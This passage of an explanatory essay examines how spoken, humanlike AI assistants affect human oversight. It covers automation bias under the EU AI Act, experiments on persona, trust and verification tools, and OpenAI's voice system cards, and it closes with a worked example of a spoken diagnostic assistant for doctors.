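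Most experiments on voice and persona tested people in the position of consumers, so their results may not apply to professionals who supervise AI systems. Someone who asks an assistant about melatonin at home has no training in supervising it and may have no second source at hand, but she can usually take her time, and nobody expects her to follow the answer. Doctors or recruiters appointed to supervise a system have training, other sources of information and the authority to overrule it. However, they may also have hundreds of cases to get through, and their mistakes mostly harm other people. Mosier's experiments with airline pilots showed that trained professionals can still rely too much on automation.

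The EU's AI Act regulates how appointed supervisors oversee high-risk systems, which include those used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". A voice that delivers recommendations is presumably part of that interface. The table matches the article's main requirements to the four steps.

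| Step | What a provider must enable the supervisor to do |
|---|---|
| Notice | Understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and remain aware of automation bias |
| Get independent evidence | Nothing explicit for most systems |
| Judge | Interpret the output correctly |
| Override | Disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system safely |

Remote biometric identification is an exception to the second row. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although the law allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control.

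In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the EU's AI Act. As far as they know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to appoint supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. People who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes do not count as deployers under the Act.

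This division only partly matches the causes of automation bias. A provider controls the voice and the instructions, while a deployer, such as a hospital or employer, controls the workload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have to make supervisors aware of the bias. They worry that providers will treat their own duty as merely giving notice, when Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also note that a design that encourages over-reliance does not by itself make a system high-risk. A company can therefore give an assistant a very persuasive persona without bringing it under Article 14.

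Enforcement will be difficult because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias. Careful supervisors also make mistakes, so experts would need to examine many decisions or find signs of inattention, such as approvals that came too quickly. Sometimes people cannot agree on which output was wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%, but a supervisor might still reasonably consider the selection fair.

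Too much correction can also do harm. For example, a qualified applicant can lose an interview because a supervisor rejects sound recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers, by naming only automation bias, may have chosen to tolerate some human error so that people keep the power to decide.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act's transparency rules, which require companies to disclose some uses of AI, have applied since August 2026.

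### The dispute over humanlike personas

Critics of humanlike personas argue that a company can make any system sound confident or warm, however often it is wrong. The persona then encourages people to defer to the system more than its accuracy justifies, and those who do have no reason to suspect that their trust is misplaced.

The strongest evidence against a general version of this argument is *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), a study by four researchers who worked at Google. In the study, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. Some talked to a version with a human name, an informal style and varying response times, some to one that showed empathy and asked social questions, and some to one with all of these features. The rest talked to a plain, factual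 version with a robot icon.

People who used the most humanlike version rated it about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than a second group rated the plain version, but no more competent or intelligent. Both groups then played a game with real stakes, in which they entrusted almost identical shares of 100 points to the AI. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. The humanlike version did lead to longer exchanges, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

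Results in some countries differed from the overall averages. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one of the humanlike versions. These comparisons are exploratory because only about 100 people per country used each version.

Entrusting points to a partner is also different from believing its advice. The game measures whether people expect fair treatment, and nobody received wrong advice to accept or reject. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that a voice, or a conversation about medicine or money, might produce stronger effects. Their experiment makes it hard to argue that any humanlike feature automatically increases trust. It does not contradict the written experiment in which a warm style made people agree with more wrong answers, because that study measured agreement rather than expected fairness.

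Defenders of spoken assistants emphasise that a surgeon or driver can listen without looking away. Without speech, a blind person, or someone who reads poorly, may have to rely on a relative or go without the information. A written answer is no use to them, so it is the wrong comparison for a spoken one. Speech could even strengthen their oversight by giving them a second source. A voice can also sound urgent in an emergency and doubtful when the system is unsure, which would help people decide what to check.

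Most of these arguments support using speech more than they support giving the assistant a humanlike persona. A plain synthetic voice lets users look elsewhere as well as a charming one does, and it can give blind users the same information, so critics could accept these arguments and still object to the charm. The disagreement is sharper about expressive tone, because designers decide when the voice sounds doubtful and when it sounds certain.

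Defenders of humanlike personas can reply that people like them and may not use an assistant they find unpleasant. In an earlier survey of 1,100 people, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that 76% wanted AI to be more humanlike than the chatbot they had just used. People do want such personas, then, but those who enjoy a system more do not necessarily supervise it better.

### What developers say about humanlike voices

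OpenAI raised one of these concerns in 2024 in the system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's safety. The Star's *Can you be emotionally reliant on an AI voice?* (2024) reports that the company considered whether users might become emotionally reliant on the new humanlike voice. Some early testers had used language that suggested they were forming a connection with the model.

OpenAI has since made its voices more humanlike. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two models, released in July, that listen while they talk and can follow pauses and interruptions. The company presents this as a way to make conversation feel more natural. As a safeguard, it also added software that checks the spoken conversation as it unfolds and can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or end the call.

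OpenAI tested the models on recordings from users who had agreed to share them, choosing cases that its previous voice models had handled poorly. On emotional reliance, the larger new model scored 0.82, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, a difference that was not statistically significant. An addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card says its emotional reliance test covers unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The test could therefore miss a user who follows advice to take a wrong dose without feeling any attachment. The tests in the GPT-Live card also grade the model's replies, and a company would have to observe listeners to find out whether the manner of a reply that meets its policies makes them less likely to check it.

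Commercial plans make this question more pressing. Matanović (2026), in *Zanimljivo na što se kladi Silicijska dolina*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft expect conversation to replace the keyboard as the main way of using AI. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випускає нові голосові моделі для більш природних розмов у реальному часі*, reports that OpenAI designed its new voice mode for longer conversations. Atty Eleti, who leads the product, described talking to it for 30 to 40 minutes on walks. He also expects people to direct AI agents by voice through long, complex tasks. Those people would be supervising the agents, but might know of their work mainly through a spoken summary.

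Companies that sell voice agents to businesses may want callers to feel confident. Shawn Wen, technology chief of the voice company PolyAI, told a conference that customer-service agents should not sound robotic (Сизов, 2026, *Експерти вважають, що голосовий ШІ ще не досяг свого зіркового моменту ChatGPT*). He expects callers to gain confidence over the first two or three turns, and eventually to feel that they do not need a human if the agent can solve their problem. That is reasonable for changing a booking, but in oversight, asking for a human is one way to get independent evidence, and an agent that makes people feel they do not need one could remove that check.

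### Safeguards and their tests

Liao and Sundar tested whether giving people a way to verify a chatbot's answers could counteract its conversational style. Participants saw a small icon warning of possible errors, a button they had to click before continuing, an optional button, or none of these. McVerry reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of the participants verified the information when they had the option.

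The people who chose to click the button may already have been more suspicious, so the button may not fully explain their lower trust. A good tool should lower belief in false answers and preserve belief in true ones, but the experiment couldn't test the latter because the chatbot gave everyone false information. In speech, a listener would need a simple command such as "check that", and the assistant would have to consult another source and wait for the result. If it then read out the result in the same persuasive voice, people might accept the check as uncritically as the answer.

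Kim and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it included both right and wrong chatbot answers. Each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers. The chatbot gave its answer alone or with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the shares of answers that people followed.

| What the chatbot gave | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
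|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | +0.10 | −0.79 |

Sensitivity starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so the false answers often seemed more plausible than the true ones. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept the chatbot's answers, right or wrong, while sources mainly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although people remained poor at this.

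Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer with sources attached, participants opened at least one about a quarter of the time, and 63% of those who did still gave the wrong answer. They rejected about 9% of these wrong answers after opening a source and another 18% without opening one. The sources were mostly accurate, but a real chatbot's may not be. A spoken assistant would have to name its source aloud and send the link to a screen, and someone driving or washing dishes would probably open it even less often.

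People also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (70% of the time, compared with 83% for consistent explanations). Three of the 12 wrong answers had contradictory explanations. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three answers may just have been easier to doubt. To notice the Brazil contradiction in speech, a listener would have to remember the first population while hearing the second, then divide them. A voice assistant would need to point out the contradiction, or at least show a transcript.

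Of the possible safeguards, a voice seems best suited to expressing uncertainty. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which people's confidence in a model came closer to its accuracy when its explanations matched its internal confidence. But the uncertain voice that Zhang and colleagues tested barely changed how much listeners trusted a false statement. Words such as "I'm about 60% sure" might work better than a hesitant tone. A spoken test would have to compare the two using both right and wrong answers, and record which answers people checked.

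*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detailed warnings help people decide when to use AI for health information. Of the 500 participants, 384 read a series of cards about particular risks, with examples, while 116 saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Confidence in deciding when to use AI was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Any improvement in confidence from the cards is probably very small, since the upper limit of the estimate was 0.07 standard deviations.

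The cards did not give people the confidence the researchers had predicted, although people who understood AI better were more confident with the cards than without them. The study did not measure whether people made better choices, and someone who learns about a risk may be right to feel less sure of their judgement. Other research in Blanchard and colleagues' review suggests that specific information works better than general caution. A standard warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnoses, but descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch errors on three kinds of task. A spoken warning would probably have to be short and come just before the risky part of an answer, because people could easily forget a long one at the start.

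Lower trust may not change behaviour, even when the evidence is on the screen. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited text written by a language model, using two interfaces. One gave ordinary citations, and the other matched each claim to evidence and marked unsupported claims. The researchers trusted the model less with the detailed interface but did not change its text significantly more. They were short of time, and the extra information cluttered the screen. With 26 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate change. Reading out every claim and its evidence would take far longer than displaying them, so a spoken version would have to be limited to the few claims that mattered most.

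Slowing people down has shown more promise. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose written cases, see a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence, and then make a final decision. After each case, the doctors learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. Low trust also led to mistakes, as doctors then rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, up from 40%.

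People over-relied on the AI in these cases even though its stated confidence matched its accuracy. Over-reliance fell when, at moments of high trust, the AI either gave reasons why its own recommendation might be wrong or made people wait. Adapting explanations to high and low trust reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Pauses did not help people accept more good advice. The experiments relied on people reporting their trust after every case, because the researchers could not infer it accurately from behaviour. A voice assistant that kept asking how much its user trusted it would soon become tiresome. Its pauses would also need testing, because a listener may hear silence as hesitation or a fault.

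### A spoken assistant for doctors

An assistant could advise a hospital doctor while she examines a patient. It would first ask for her own diagnosis, then give its recommendation in a firm or doubtful tone, depending on how often it has been right in similar cases. It would also show a transcript with a source.

Suppose an AI assistant gives a doctor 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and she has time to check 200. She catches every error among those she checks. She accepts 40% of the unchecked errors when the voice is neutral and 60% when it is firm. She checks at random when the assistant has a neutral voice, but when it has an expressive voice, she checks the 200 that sound doubtful.

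| Voice | Errors she checks | Errors she does not check | Errors she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20 | 80 | 32 |
| Tone matches accuracy well | 80 | 20 | 12 |
| Tone unrelated to accuracy | 20 | 80 | 48 |

An expressive voice is therefore the best of the three when its tone matches the reliability of its advice, and the worst when it doesn't. With these numbers, it beats the neutral voice only if fewer than about 53 of the 100 errors come in the firm tone. The hospital would have to measure that share with its own patients, and again whenever the developer changed the model.

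The evidence does not yet fully support any part of this design. Listeners can often recognise an uncertain tone, but the design assumes that doctors would respond by checking. The transcript should make contradictions easier to spot if the doctor looks at it, but it might not cancel the effect of the voice. In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, a voice slightly raised accuracy ratings even with the text on screen. Every doctor in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments made an initial diagnosis, so there was no comparison group to show whether asking for one first helps. They cite other research in which steps that make people stop and think reduced over-reliance, but the doctors in their experiments still accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses when trust was high.

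Asking first also leaves a record. The hospital could count how often the doctor abandons a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, and whether she does so more often when the voice is firm. Laux and Ruschemeier think that proving automation bias usually takes many decisions, which this record would provide. The hospital could also see whether she ignores good advice.

Little of this would work for a driver about to hit something. She cannot read a transcript or discuss her judgement in the second or two available, and a doubtful tone would only delay her. The assistant could still ask her view on which route to take, but for emergencies its designers must make most of the checks before she hears the voice.
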